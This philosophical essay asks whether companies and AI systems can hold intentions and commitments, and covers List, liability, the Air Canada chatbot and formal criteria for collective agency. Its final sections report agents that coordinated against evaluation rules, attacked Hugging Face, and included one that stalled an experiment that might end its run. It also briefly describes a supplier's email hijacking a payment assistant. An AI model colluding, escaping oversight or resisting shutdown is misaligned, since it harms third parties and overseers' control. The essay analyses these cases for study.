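A legal rule can be useful even if it misdescribes minds, so the last two rows don't establish that companies really have intentions of their own, though realists might take them as evidence. Under an old English rule, an object that caused someone's death was forfeit as a "deodand", and in practice its owner paid its value. After a railway accident at Sonning in 1841, a coroner's jury imposed a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and its wagons. Such payments gave railway companies a reason to take more care, but nobody needed to believe that the engine had meant any harm. Courts might likewise attribute intentions to companies because this deters misconduct and puts the cost on those who profit from it.

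The evidence lawyers collect may still help a realist, even if the verdict doesn't. Suppose a college recruited unsuitable students, found new ways to do so whenever a regulator closed off the old ones, and carried on after its managers had been replaced. A functionalist would have good reason to say that the college intended to recruit them, even if no statute allowed a court to say so.

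## Could an AI system hold a commitment?

If a college can keep an intention while its managers change, it is hard to see why an agent must consist of particular people, or of people at all. List and Pettit's first example of an agent was the robot that keeps bottles upright. List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that companies and AI systems can both be agents distinct from any human being, and that the older debate about companies should therefore help with the newer one about machines.

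List suggests that a group agent is a special case of an AI system, one that runs on people instead of electronics. He borrows the phrase "social software" from Rohit Parikh, who used it for voting systems and other procedures that work like computer programs. He compares Dennett's intentional stance with Alan Turing's test, which asks whether a machine could pass for a person in a written conversation, and expects a system that passes a suitable version of one test to pass the other. But he treats passing as evidence of agency, not as what makes something an agent. The distinction matters for language models, which learn from human writing and might pass for a person without having a person's stable aims.

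List also points out that a company's attitudes supervene on its members, whereas an AI system's states do not supervene on anyone's opinions. Its designers influence it only causally, much as parents influence a child. This makes a deflationary account like Ludwig's harder to apply to AI systems. When a chess program prepares to trade queens, "it plans to trade queens" can hardly be short for what the programmers plan, since they may not know what position it has reached. Someone who doubts that the program has plans would do better to say, with Searle, that it only behaves as if it did.

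### Does the system control what it does?

List has since applied his three conditions for free will to AI systems. The first, intentional agency, is hard to assess in a language model. The same model may give inconsistent answers to different users, or to one user who rephrases a question. Critics have also called such models "stochastic parrots" that only produce statistically likely text.

List answers with an argument from Levinstein and Herrmann. Even if training rewards a model only for predicting text, an accurate map of the world may help it predict, just as true beliefs about flights help someone get from Prague to Toronto. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units inside language models that tracked places and dates, and representations that persisted when the prompt was reworded. This is some evidence that a model can have something like beliefs about where cities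 are. It is weaker evidence on whether a model has the lasting aims that a commitment requires.

The second condition is that the agent could do one thing or another, which may seem impossible for a deterministic program. List replies that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. Many different electronic states might fit the description "wants a quick route and believes both roads are clear", and some might lead the system to take the left-hand road and others the right. Both roads are therefore possible given its beliefs and aims, even though its exact electronic state allows only one. He thinks the system has a choice in the relevant sense if the description in terms of beliefs and aims best explains what it does.

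List doesn't think every program has free will. We can explain a simple chess computer by a rule that takes each position to the next, without mentioning choice, so crediting it with free will would be over-interpretation. Sven Nyholm objects that AI systems generally act only when someone prompts them, so we should think of a person and a machine acting together. List compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant part of the time. He adds that a drone monitoring a coastline for months could respond to threats that nobody had defined in advance.

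Free will in this sense is not enough for moral responsibility. List thinks great apes probably have such free will but largely lack the capacity for moral judgment. Companies can acquire that capacity through compliance departments and ethics committees, and he sees no reason in principle why a machine could not acquire it too. In 2021 he did not claim that any machine had done so. Moral judgments also have to guide what the system does, so the fact that language models can now discuss moral questions at length does not by itself show that they have the capacity.

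### Who answers for a machine?

List wants to prevent people from escaping blame by saying that "the algorithm did it". People may be responsible for what an AI system does because they operated it, authorised its use or designed it. But they may all have been careful, and the system may still do something for which we would have blamed a human being. He therefore proposes that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible, with money or insurance to back this up. He proposes a similar rule for powerful companies.

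To make a machine such as a self-driving car fit to be held responsible, designers could try writing moral rules into it or training it on thousands of traffic situations, each paired with the right response. Rules are easier to check in advance, but philosophers have never managed to write down a complete set, and training may come closer to human judgment. List also likes a suggestion by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka that robots should carry an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can reconstruct a decision after an accident. Where a machine cannot realistically be made responsible, he would consider making its owner or operator strictly liable, meaning liable even without fault.

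*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on this proposal, objects to both parts of it. Suppose a diagnostic system makes fewer mistakes than doctors but cannot make moral judgments. If it were banned, more patients would die, and regulators can check its performance and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous. Strict liability would allow its use, but only by holding someone liable for harms that are assumed not to be fully anyone's fault. In a company, the directors at least belong to the group and have agreed to their roles. Nobody has that relationship to a medical system that keeps learning after it is sold, when its programmers have lost contact with it and the hospital can't follow every change. The comment instead suggests a no-fault insurance scheme, which would pay injured patients without holding anyone liable.

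The charge of unfairness seems to me too strong if liability only means paying. A hospital that benefits from a machine might owe patients compensation even if nobody there was careless, just as the kettle manufacturer might owe its customer. But the comment makes a good point about money. If the developer holds the funds that are supposed to make the machine responsible, this is ordinary corporate responsibility, and the machine has not committed itself to anything.

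### Is a company a good model for a machine?

In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) argue that corporate responsibility is not relevant to AI responsibility. Their main reason is that a company consists of agents and can act only through them, whereas an AI system is not made up of agents and does not have to act through them.

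Many arguments about corporate blame depend on companies being made up of people. Pettit thinks that blaming a company encourages its shareholders to watch the board more closely, but a machine has no shareholders inside it who could respond this way. Velasquez objects to punishing companies partly because the punishment falls on innocent employees. That objection doesn't apply to machines either, since a computer chip cannot be an innocent bystander. Bhargava and Velasquez also ask what holding a self-driving car responsible for a death would involve. They think infecting it with a virus would be about as useful as shooting arrows at the sky after a tornado.

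They illustrate the difference with a program that approves mortgages. A racist programmer builds his prejudice into it and later sees that he was wrong, but the program carries on as before. They think a racist organisation would change if everyone in it had the same change of heart, because its members would start to remove its racist policies. This may be too optimistic about organisations. Selznick's study of the Tennessee Valley Authority shows how arrangements can tie an organisation to policies that some of its officials dislike. Still, the program seems the clearer case of something that pursues an end nobody holds any longer. Whether it has that end as its own aim, or is just a badly made tool, depends on whether it adjusts what it does to achieve it.

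Bhargava and Velasquez argue that a company nearly always has an excuse, because it can act only as its members make it act, like someone whose brain a neuroscientist has rewired. An autonomous machine would not have this excuse, so they think it might be easier to argue directly that machines are responsible than to base the argument on companies. They leave open whether such an argument would succeed.

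Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, starts from the same difference and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks it is the machine that resembles the victim of manipulation. Suppose X wants Z to suffer. If X merely blocks every option of Y's that would spare Z, Y may still be to blame for the cruelty he picks, because he may really want to do it. If X secretly plants the desire to hurt Z in Y's mind, Y does what X wants while believing he is choosing freely, and we excuse him. Courtenage thinks designing a machine is like the second case, because the design sets what the machine will seek and how it will choose, so that its makers can be sure the machine will serve their goal.

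A company has a design too, in its charter and policies. But its members bring beliefs and desires that the charter did not give them, and they can use these to revise the charter. The manipulation is therefore only partial, and Courtenage thinks only total manipulation excuses an agent. He doesn't accept that a machine could free itself by rewriting its own code, because it would decide what to rewrite based on its original design. He thinks a random element wouldn't help either, since the designers would have chosen to put it there.

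The two papers therefore disagree about whether a company's dependence on people removes its control or preserves it, and both seem to claim too much. Björnsson and Hess have already given a reason to doubt that dependence removes control, since members' influence need not undermine a company's control if the company's own commitments shape that influence. The objection to the other claim is that people don't choose their upbringing, yet most of us think they can be responsible. Courtenage allows for this to some extent. He imagines a robot that has only the general goal of making people happy and has to learn how from those it meets. Perhaps a design this weak would leave the robot free enough to be responsible, though he does not say where the threshold lies. It is also unclear which side of the threshold a language model would fall on, since its developers do not write out its aims line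 by line but do deliberately train it towards some kinds of behaviour and away from others.

Courtenage's argument, even if it is right, is about blame. A person with planted desires still has those desires and may pursue them with great persistence. So a machine could also be committed, in the sense of having a stable intention, even if nobody could fairly blame it for acting on that intention.

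The comparison with companies gives a fairly good reason not to require a human body or brain. If a company can have aims and obligations, then lacking a body or brain of its own doesn't rule out an AI system having them too. But it doesn't follow that any particular AI system meets the other conditions. And someone who thinks that companies have no aims of their own, or have them only because people make them up, can accept the comparison without learning anything about machines from it.

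### Can a language model bind itself?

Suppose a shopkeeper uses an assistant built on a language model to pay her suppliers, and it tells her, "I will not pay any invoice over £500 without asking you first." This might create a commitment either because the assistant binds itself or because some rule treats its words as binding on it or on somebody else.

The assistant can bind itself only if its statement does more than describe an intention. To be an avowal, as Pettit thinks a company's statements are, the statement would have to create the intention it describes. If the model produces the sentence because helpful assistants say such things in the text it learned from, the statement could be a mere report, and possibly a poor one.

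Something like that can happen in a language model. The model produces its answers piece by piece, and at each step it processes the conversation so far, including its own earlier output. If its training disposes it to act consistently with that output, the sentence about invoices can guide what it does on Tuesday, even if it had no such plan before producing the sentence. In this respect the assistant resembles the merchants whose spokesperson announces that they will send two ships to Lisbon, with the later steps of the computation in place of the sailors and the buyers of cargo.

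But the sentence may not last. The software may drop it when shortening a long conversation, or the shopkeeper may open a new conversation that does not include it. A supplier's email may demand immediate payment, and the model may treat the demand as an instruction. In these cases nobody has changed their mind in any ordinary sense, but the words that were supposed to settle the matter no longer have any effect, as happens when managers ignore a mission statement.

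List's test for causal control suggests how to find out whether the words had any effect. A state makes the difference to an action if the agent would not have acted that way without it, and would still have acted that way with it in similar circumstances. A developer could run the assistant through the same month of invoices many times, with and without Monday's sentence in the record. If it asks permission equally often in both cases, its promise isn't the reason, though it may be a cautious assistant. If it asks much more often when the sentence is there, the developer should also vary the circumstances, for instance by including a supplier whose discount expires at midnight, so that keeping the promise means losing the discount.

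She would also need to compare this with a case in which the shopkeeper typed the same rule herself as an instruction. If the assistant follows the instruction and its own promise equally well, it may just be obeying whatever rules it finds in the conversation. One sign that it distinguishes them would be how it responds when the shopkeeper says, "You needn't ask me any more." Someone who has made her a promise can accept this as a release, but ought not to accept the same words from the supplier who wants the money. An assistant that got this right across many variations would at least be treating the promise as something it owed to the shopkeeper.

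A good result would show that the assistant can form a stable intention by stating it. A pledge also requires the speaker to have something to lose by breaking its word. If the assistant pays a £900 invoice without asking, the shopkeeper may lose money and the firm that supplies the assistant may lose her as a customer. The assistant normally has no money to lose, and by the following week it may have no record of what happened.

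An AI assistant's developers might retrain it to keep its word more often. This would change how later versions behave, but it would be a penalty for the system only if it frustrated some aim the system has. One could deliberately give the assistant a stake, for example by making its permission to handle payments depend on its record of keeping its word. This would support a pledge in Pettit's sense only if the prospect of losing that permission influenced what the assistant does. Otherwise the rule only protects customers from an unreliable product.

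It is also unclear who made the promise. The same model may be running in thousands of shops, and the copy in the bakery next door has no record of the first copy's conversations on Monday. The supplier may also replace the model with a newer one in June. The kettle company's promise outlasted the chief executive who made it because she made it in her official role. An assistant's promise could outlast a change of model if the assistant kept a list of its promises and every new version had to read it before acting.

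We should then say that the commitment belongs to the whole arrangement, including the list, and not to the model alone. Christian List makes a similar point about free will, which he ascribes to the system that makes choices and not to the computer that runs it. The copy in the bakery belongs to a different arrangement and has promised nothing. This way of counting seems reasonable, but it means that a language model without a lasting record can bind itself only during a conversation.

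### Is the machine making a promise at all?

All this assumes that the sentence about invoices could be a promise. Philosophers of language call promising a speech act, something we can do by saying, and meaning, that we are doing it. On a common view, speech acts require intentions, which many people hesitate to say machines have.

*What Might Machines Mean?* (Green and Michel, 2022) distinguishes assertion from signalling, which is less demanding. A petrol gauge or a brightly coloured frog signals because design or evolution has fitted it to convey information, and a machine that produces sentences can signal with words. But signalling doesn't make anyone answerable the way assertion does. A person who asserts that Dodoma is the capital of Tanzania commits herself to the truth of the claim, so others can criticise her for being wrong or, more seriously, for lying.

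To narrow the gap, Green and Michel follow D. M. Armstrong in replacing intentions with objectives. One can have an objective with little confidence of achieving it, and they think objectives, unlike some kinds of intention, have no close tie to consciousness. They say that to have more than the bare goal of a heat-seeking missile, a machine must represent a state of affairs, such as a marble being in a bowl, as something to bring about. It must also be able to tell marbles from dice and to infer that a marble in the bowl is not in the cup. If a machine meets these conditions, they are willing to say that it has objectives, whether or not it has experiences.

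Green and Michel propose that an artificial speaker typically acts as a proxy, performing speech acts on behalf of the people who created it. They do not conclude that it makes promises of its own. Someone who announces that the city council has approved the money for a bus station has not approved anything herself, and may have voted against it. In the same way, an airline's chatbot could commit the airline without committing itself. Green and Michel doubt that their strategy will work for every kind of speech act.

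In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer whose grandmother had died that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused to pay, arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to compensate him. It found that the airline had been careless about the accuracy of what it told customers, not that it had broken a promise. The decision still fits the idea of a proxy well, because it depended on whose website the chatbot was speaking for. The tribunal did not decide whether the chatbot meant anything by what it said.

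### Commitments that do not depend on a mind

Computer scientists who design software agents talk about commitments for a different reason. They need to know what one program may expect of another when different companies built them and neither will reveal how its program works. Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, distinguishes psychological commitment, which is an agent's attachment to its own plan, from social commitment, which one party (the debtor) has towards another (the creditor). A social commitment also has a context, such as an online marketplace whose rules apply to both parties and which may penalise a debtor who defaults.

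A social commitment is usually conditional. In one of Singh's examples Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera. If we suppose that Bianca is to ship it once Alessia has paid, there are four possible situations:

| Has Alessia paid? | Has Bianca shipped the camera? | Bianca's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | still conditional |
| yes | no | "detached": she now has to ship it |
| yes | yes | discharged |
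| no | yes | discharged early |

If the second situation never becomes the third, Bianca has violated her commitment. Alessia can release her from it or assign her claim to a friend, and Bianca can delegate the job to someone else. A program can track all this from the messages, without any information about the other party's inner states.

Singh argues that a commitment isn't a goal. An airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats is committed to every passenger, but it can't have the goal of boarding them all. It expects some of them not to turn up, and it compensates people if too many do. A commitment isn't a shared belief either. Even if Bianca made her offer only to stop Alessia from buying elsewhere, and Alessia suspects this, Alessia can still complain if no camera arrives. Singh adds that programs exchanging messages with unpredictable delays generally cannot reach the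 endless layers of belief about one another's beliefs that some theories require, the same difficulty that kept the two generals from attacking. Gilbert's joint commitment depends on this kind of common knowledge, so it is hard to apply to software.

On this approach the shopkeeper's assistant could easily be a debtor. It needs only a convention that gives its message the meaning of a commitment, and a context that recognises it as a party. But Singh says that a commitment always arises from something the debtor itself communicated, whereas a designer can impose an obligation by fiat. A rule in the assistant's software that blocks large payments may therefore be very effective without being the assistant's commitment in his sense.

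He also says that obligations have a moral connotation that his commitments lack. His commitments are closer to moves in a game. The rules make it true that Bianca now has to ship the camera, but whether breaking them wrongs anyone is a separate question. The ordinary morality of promises settles that question when two people are selling a camera. It may not settle it for two programs, unless somebody behind one program has relied on somebody behind the other.

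Legislators could go further and make the assistant a party in law. In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would have to make good any damage they caused. List takes the idea seriously because companies need the right to own property and make contracts for much of what they do, and some machines may come to need similar rights. Bhargava and Velasquez accept that companies' legal personhood is a precedent for such a status, but deny that it shows anything about whether robots can be morally responsible.

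That seems right, and it applies to debt as well as blame. A dead man's estate can owe money although it intends nothing, and a statute could let the assistant owe the shopkeeper £900 on the same basis. The value of her claim would depend on whether the statute also required someone to fund the assistant's account.

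## What happens to group agency when some or all members are AI systems?

Some AI systems work for one person, such as a shopkeeper. Others work inside organisations, where they may answer customers, make some of the decisions or, in principle, run the whole business. Some groups consist entirely of AI agents. Each of these steps removes some of the human participation that accounts of group agency usually assume.

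### Voice or notice board?

The Air Canada chatbot that gave Jake Moffatt, a bereaved customer, wrong information about refunds was speaking for a human organisation. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot's answer gave him 90 days from the ticket's date of issue to send in a form for the reduced fare, but linked to a page on which the airline ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets for $1,630.36 in all and applied for the reduced fare within a week. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

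Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", an often repeated phrase that was not the airline's own. The argument is broader than that, because it would also cover an employee on the telephone. An organisation can speak only through representatives, so if the argument were right, Air Canada would not be liable for anything that anyone told its customers. The airline did not explain why it believed the argument was right.

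The tribunal answered that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that customers need not check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, the difference between the ticket price and the estimated bereavement fare, which is also what Moffatt would have saved if the airline had honoured the chatbot's answer. But the tribunal relied on negligence, not on a promise, so its reasoning would not have helped Moffatt if the airline had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

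The decision has limited weight as a precedent because, as Business Law Today notes, the tribunal is not a court. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) calls the decision an incremental development of earlier law about pre-programmed tools. Air Canada never told the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so we don't know whether it composed the answer or retrieved a prepared one.

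An authorised voice, in Pettit's sense, needs members who go along with it. Air Canada's staff kept following the written policy instead of the chatbot's answer, so the answer never gave the airline an intention to pay late claims. Similarly, a railway that displays the wrong departure time doesn't thereby intend to run a train then, though it may owe something to a passenger who relied on the display.

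Suppose that whenever another airline's chatbot grants a refund, the payment system sends the money and the staff treat the matter as closed. The chatbot's answers would then settle what the airline does about refunds, as a human manager's decisions might. It would be an authorised voice for that part of the business, even if it worked the same way as Air Canada's chatbot.

### Blaming a mixed group

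That second airline has handed some of its decisions to a machine, but it need not be any less of an agent as a result. If Kendy Hess's fictional company Acme replaced the chemist who stores its solvent with a machine that followed the same policy, the policy would still be Acme's. Hess gave a keynote lecture at a conference in Oxford in July 2025. The programme, the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, gives its title as "Humans in the Noose: Organizational Structure as AI Technology". The title recalls List's description of group agents as running on people instead of electronics.

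It is harder to say whether we could blame the organisation. Toni Erskine, a scholar of international relations, spoke at the same conference about distinguishing "flesh-and-blood", institutional and synthetic moral agents, and about the danger of misplaced responsibility. She thinks institutions such as states can be moral agents but current AI systems are not. If she is right, a ministry can be responsible for a bad decision but its software can't, so the ministry would be wrong to blame the software.

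This assumes that the ministry remains a moral agent when software does much of its work. The philosopher David Storrs-Fox, who opened the conference, doubts that we can take this for granted. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, written before the conference, argues as follows:

1. An agent is culpable only if it has some grasp of moral matters. We don't blame a dog for dirtying a carpet, because dogs lack this.
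2. A group can grasp moral matters through its human members.
3. Current AI systems can't grasp them, so a mixed group has to rely on its remaining human members.
4. An agent is culpable for a particular action only if it could have brought its moral grasp to bear on that action.
5. A mixed group is therefore culpable for an action only if human beings played an appropriate role in bringing it about.

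Suppose the kettle manufacturer lets AI systems choose its wiring, test its kettles and approve them for sale. If an engineer sees the test results and can stop production, the company can use her understanding of the danger. If the only people left work in payroll, it can't, and on this view it isn't culpable when a kettle catches fire. Storrs-Fox concludes that regulators should care about where humans work in an organisation, but he doesn't say in this piece exactly which roles they must fill.

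Storrs-Fox argues that it isn't enough to blame the human members of a mixed group. His example is the scandal in which Britain's National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products. Many people contributed, but each may have had only a small share of the blame, and he thinks that only the group was fully to blame for the harm. We also can't always treat the human members of a mixed group as a smaller group agent. The left-handed employees of a company don't form an agent, because nothing coordinates them apart from the company as a whole. The same could be true of its human employees if machines did all the other jobs.

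The fourth premise could give companies a reason to keep people away from dangerous decisions. Storrs-Fox could answer that somebody decided to leave the engineer out, and that we can blame the company for that earlier decision. That answer is plausible if managers foresaw the danger, but less so if the company replaced its staff one by one and nobody considered the overall result.

The third premise depends on what a grasp of moral matters requires. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* reports that most philosophers think current robots and AI agents don't meet the conditions for moral agency, although they disagree about what those conditions are. Hess's argument about Acme's rule against profiting from harm also gives a reason to doubt the second premise. If what matters is how reliably the rule guides the company, machines might apply it as well as people do. A defender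 of Storrs-Fox would have to say that somebody must also understand the reason for the rule, perhaps because new cases will arise that no rule covers.

### A company without members

The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that existing law in the United States already allows a company to carry on without human members. His proposal uses the limited liability company, or LLC, whose members can arrange its affairs largely as they like in an operating agreement. It has four steps:

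1. A person sets up an LLC and is its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a certain piece of software decides.
3. She transfers to the company whatever property the software will need.
4. She resigns, which leaves the company with no members.

The company could still own property, make contracts and sue. The software could in effect do these things through the company, even though no legislature has made software a legal person.

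The fourth step is the most doubtful. Under a model statute that a number of states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. He has also suggested that two LLCs could each become the other's only member, so that neither lacks a member.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI regulation, rejects Bayern's reading of the law. A court might also question how an agreement can stay in force after everyone who made it has left the company. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki accepts that algorithms could control companies, but thinks such companies would be dangerous because criminals could use them and a company with no people in it would be hard to deter. He doubts that American states would stop such companies, because states compete to attract company registrations.

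Even if Bayern is right about the law, his company may not be a group agent. It resembles Hobbes's company of merchants with a single spokesperson, except that only the spokesperson remains. If one program decides everything, "the company intends to buy a warehouse" seems to mean only that the program intends this, or behaves as if it did. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, classifies the corporation as a collective, legal, non-human agent, and treats an individual AI system with legal agency as a separate and controversial case. Bayern's company would formally belong to the first category, but in practice it would be an individual AI system with legal agency.

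The company run by Bayern's software would still differ from the abandoned medical company, whose charter recorded a goal that nobody was pursuing, because the software could look for a cheaper warehouse or renegotiate a contract. A functionalist can therefore ascribe a goal to the program rather than the company, which adds only the legal power to act.

### When do several programs make one agent?

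A group agent without human members would have to consist of several AI systems that together pursue something. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) offer a formal criterion for this in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. Like interpretivists, they ask whether we can predict what a group does by treating it as a single rational agent with a goal. They also require the predictions to remain correct when someone intervenes to change the circumstances or the members' preferences.

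Their simplest example is an actor-critic system, a common design for programs that learn from rewards. The actor chooses an action, and its goal is a high score from the critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its goal is to predict accurately. Neither part has the goal of getting the reward.

Suppose such a system is choosing between two roads for a delivery van, and the reward is arriving on time. The van arrives on time with probability 0.8 if the road is clear and 0.2 if it is jammed. The left road is clear with probability 0.3 and the right with probability 0.6. An accurate critic gives the roads these scores:

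- left: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38
- right: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

The actor picks the right-hand road because its score is higher. If roadworks lower that road's chance of being clear to 0.1, its score falls to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, and the actor switches to the left-hand road. A much simpler model, with one agent that wants the van to arrive on time, predicts both choices.

The criterion requires this agreement to hold in general. Let *V* be the variables in the detailed model of the members, and let *τ* translate their values into those of the simpler model, whose variables are *V*\*. Let *y* be an intervention on the detailed model, and let *ω* translate it into an intervention on the simpler one. For every intervention that *ω* covers, the probabilities must match:

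*P*(*τ*(*V*)) after *y* = *P*(*V*\*) after *ω*(*y*)

We should get the same answer whether we change the detailed model and then simplify it, or simplify it first and then make the corresponding change. If the answers match and the simpler model contains an agent that responds rationally to a goal, the members together count as that agent.

Anything could be described as an agent that is indifferent to every outcome, since whatever it did would be rational. To exclude such trivial cases, Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its way of choosing changes in response to changes elsewhere in the model. They prove that, under certain conditions, members who never adjust in this way can't together form a non-trivial agent.

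Even members with identical goals may fail the test. In one of their examples, two players receive the same payoff and can settle on either of two pairs of choices, one better than the other. A single agent controlling both players would always choose the better pair. If each player only responds as well as possible to the other's choice, they may get stuck on the worse pair, so they don't count as one agent. They do count as one if each chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt. Raimo Tuomela drew a similar lesson from his game of High and Low, but he thought the players had to ask what "we" should do. This test requires only that they reason in a way that reliably leads to the better result.

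Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country chose how much to pollute, and the simulation varied how much the citizens gained from pollution, as a tax might. A computer model then predicted each country's choice by treating the country as one agent. The researchers compared these predictions with a fixed guess, which was the average amount of pollution the countries chose before any change in preferences.

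| How each country decided | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the fixed guess |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising citizens' total benefit, with payments that make honesty worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Adopting the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Following one citizen picked at random | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The first two procedures made each country behave much like a single agent. The third did not, because each new draw could give the country different preferences. A permanent dictator, like Hobbes's spokesperson, would presumably have worked better.

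This is close to the predictive test that would interest an interpretivist, but it leaves part of the dispute with Moen open. The one-agent model predicted better than a fixed guess, but not better than a model of the citizens, which supplied the right answers. The delivery system also has a goal that neither of its parts has, but describing those parts explains all its choices. It therefore does not support the strong reading, on which the group's purpose cannot be stated in terms of members' attitudes at all.

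### The agents on the message board

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated through a shared message board during a cybersecurity evaluation in which they were supposed to work separately. About 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) asks what kind of collective the agents formed. He relies on an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. He uses "the Board" to mean the social order that arose among the agents, not the message board software.

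He finds that nobody had designed the Board and that its conventions and projects outlasted the individual agents. He also finds that it contained different roles, such as coordinators and recruiters, and that the agents treated what it prescribed as a reason to act. For example, one agent promised to take part in an experiment that might end its own run, and then tried to delay. Another agent reminded it to "please honor commit", and the first agent's written reasoning ended with "We'll honor".

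The exchange resembles Gilbert's case of Marta, who can demand that José keep walking to the bank. But Grinbaum claims only that the first agent treated the second's demand as a reason, not that the second had a right to make it. He also warns that an agent's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour. The models learned words such as "commitment" from the human texts they were trained on. AI systems also helped the investigators choose which messages to examine, and nobody knows how typical those messages were.

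Grinbaum concludes that the Board was "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". Its membership kept changing, and it had no stable definition, no unified procedure for making decisions and no mechanism for holding it responsible. The missing procedure is the most serious gap on Pettit's account, because without one nothing settled what the Board as a whole thought or intended. One agent assigned many tasks, but it was not the main coordinator of the attack.

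The causal criterion doesn't require such a procedure, so applying it could lead to a different conclusion. Researchers would have to propose a goal for the whole group, rerun the evaluation with changes such as a missing coordinator or an altered task, and check whether the goal predicted how the group adapted. Even a detailed record of one incident can't replace these experiments. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss groups of language models only as a subject for future work.

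The Board also had no founding act, whereas Pettit thinks the founders of a group agent must jointly adopt its goals and rules. Grinbaum expects people to invent a founding act in retrospect. Within days of the investigators' report, journalists were writing about a "swarm" and a "hive mind". Grinbaum's title refers to an ancient Jewish story in which two hundred angels plan to come down to earth and break a prohibition. Their leader fears the others will leave him to be punished alone, so they all swear an oath on Mount Hermon.

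Grinbaum thinks the journalists found something real, because the Board was influencing the agents before anyone told its story. But he compares its independence from the agents to that of queues and markets, which also constrain the people who create them. A queue has no goals, so this kind of influence is not enough to make something an agent.

### Acquiescence or an ant colony?

Pettit defines group agency as something human beings exercise together, so by definition a group of AI systems can't have it. His reason for requiring members to acquiesce is more informative. He accepts that an ant colony pursues goals as one agent and that each ant is also an agent. But the ants contribute more or less mechanically, without the discretion that lets us ask a person to justify what she does for a group.

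The two parts of the delivery system belong in the same category as the ants. The critic predicts and the actor compares scores, but neither represents the system they belong to. The agents on the message board are harder to classify. A member who acquiesces must at least know that she is contributing. One agent wrote "We should obey collective", so it seems to represent a group and its own place in it. Some agents also refused to do what others asked, and an agent can produce a justification when asked.

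Whether this amounts to acquiescence depends on whether the agent's representation of the group affects what it does. Researchers could test this by adapting the test for the shopkeeper's assistant, this time varying what the group stands to gain. If the agent kept its word only when the group had a use for the result, that would be some evidence that it was contributing knowingly, at least in a functionalist's sense. If it complied with any message phrased as a reminder, it would be responding to a cue, more like an ant following a scent.

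In one respect, an ant colony does better than the Board. It reliably finds food and nesting sites in changing conditions, even though ants don't acquiesce in anything. The agents may have come closer to acquiescing, but they had no settled voice to acquiesce in. Without one, the Board could not have made a commitment to anyone outside it. One agent could hold another to its word, but if Hugging Face had wanted a promise that the attack would not happen again, it would have had to ask OpenAI.
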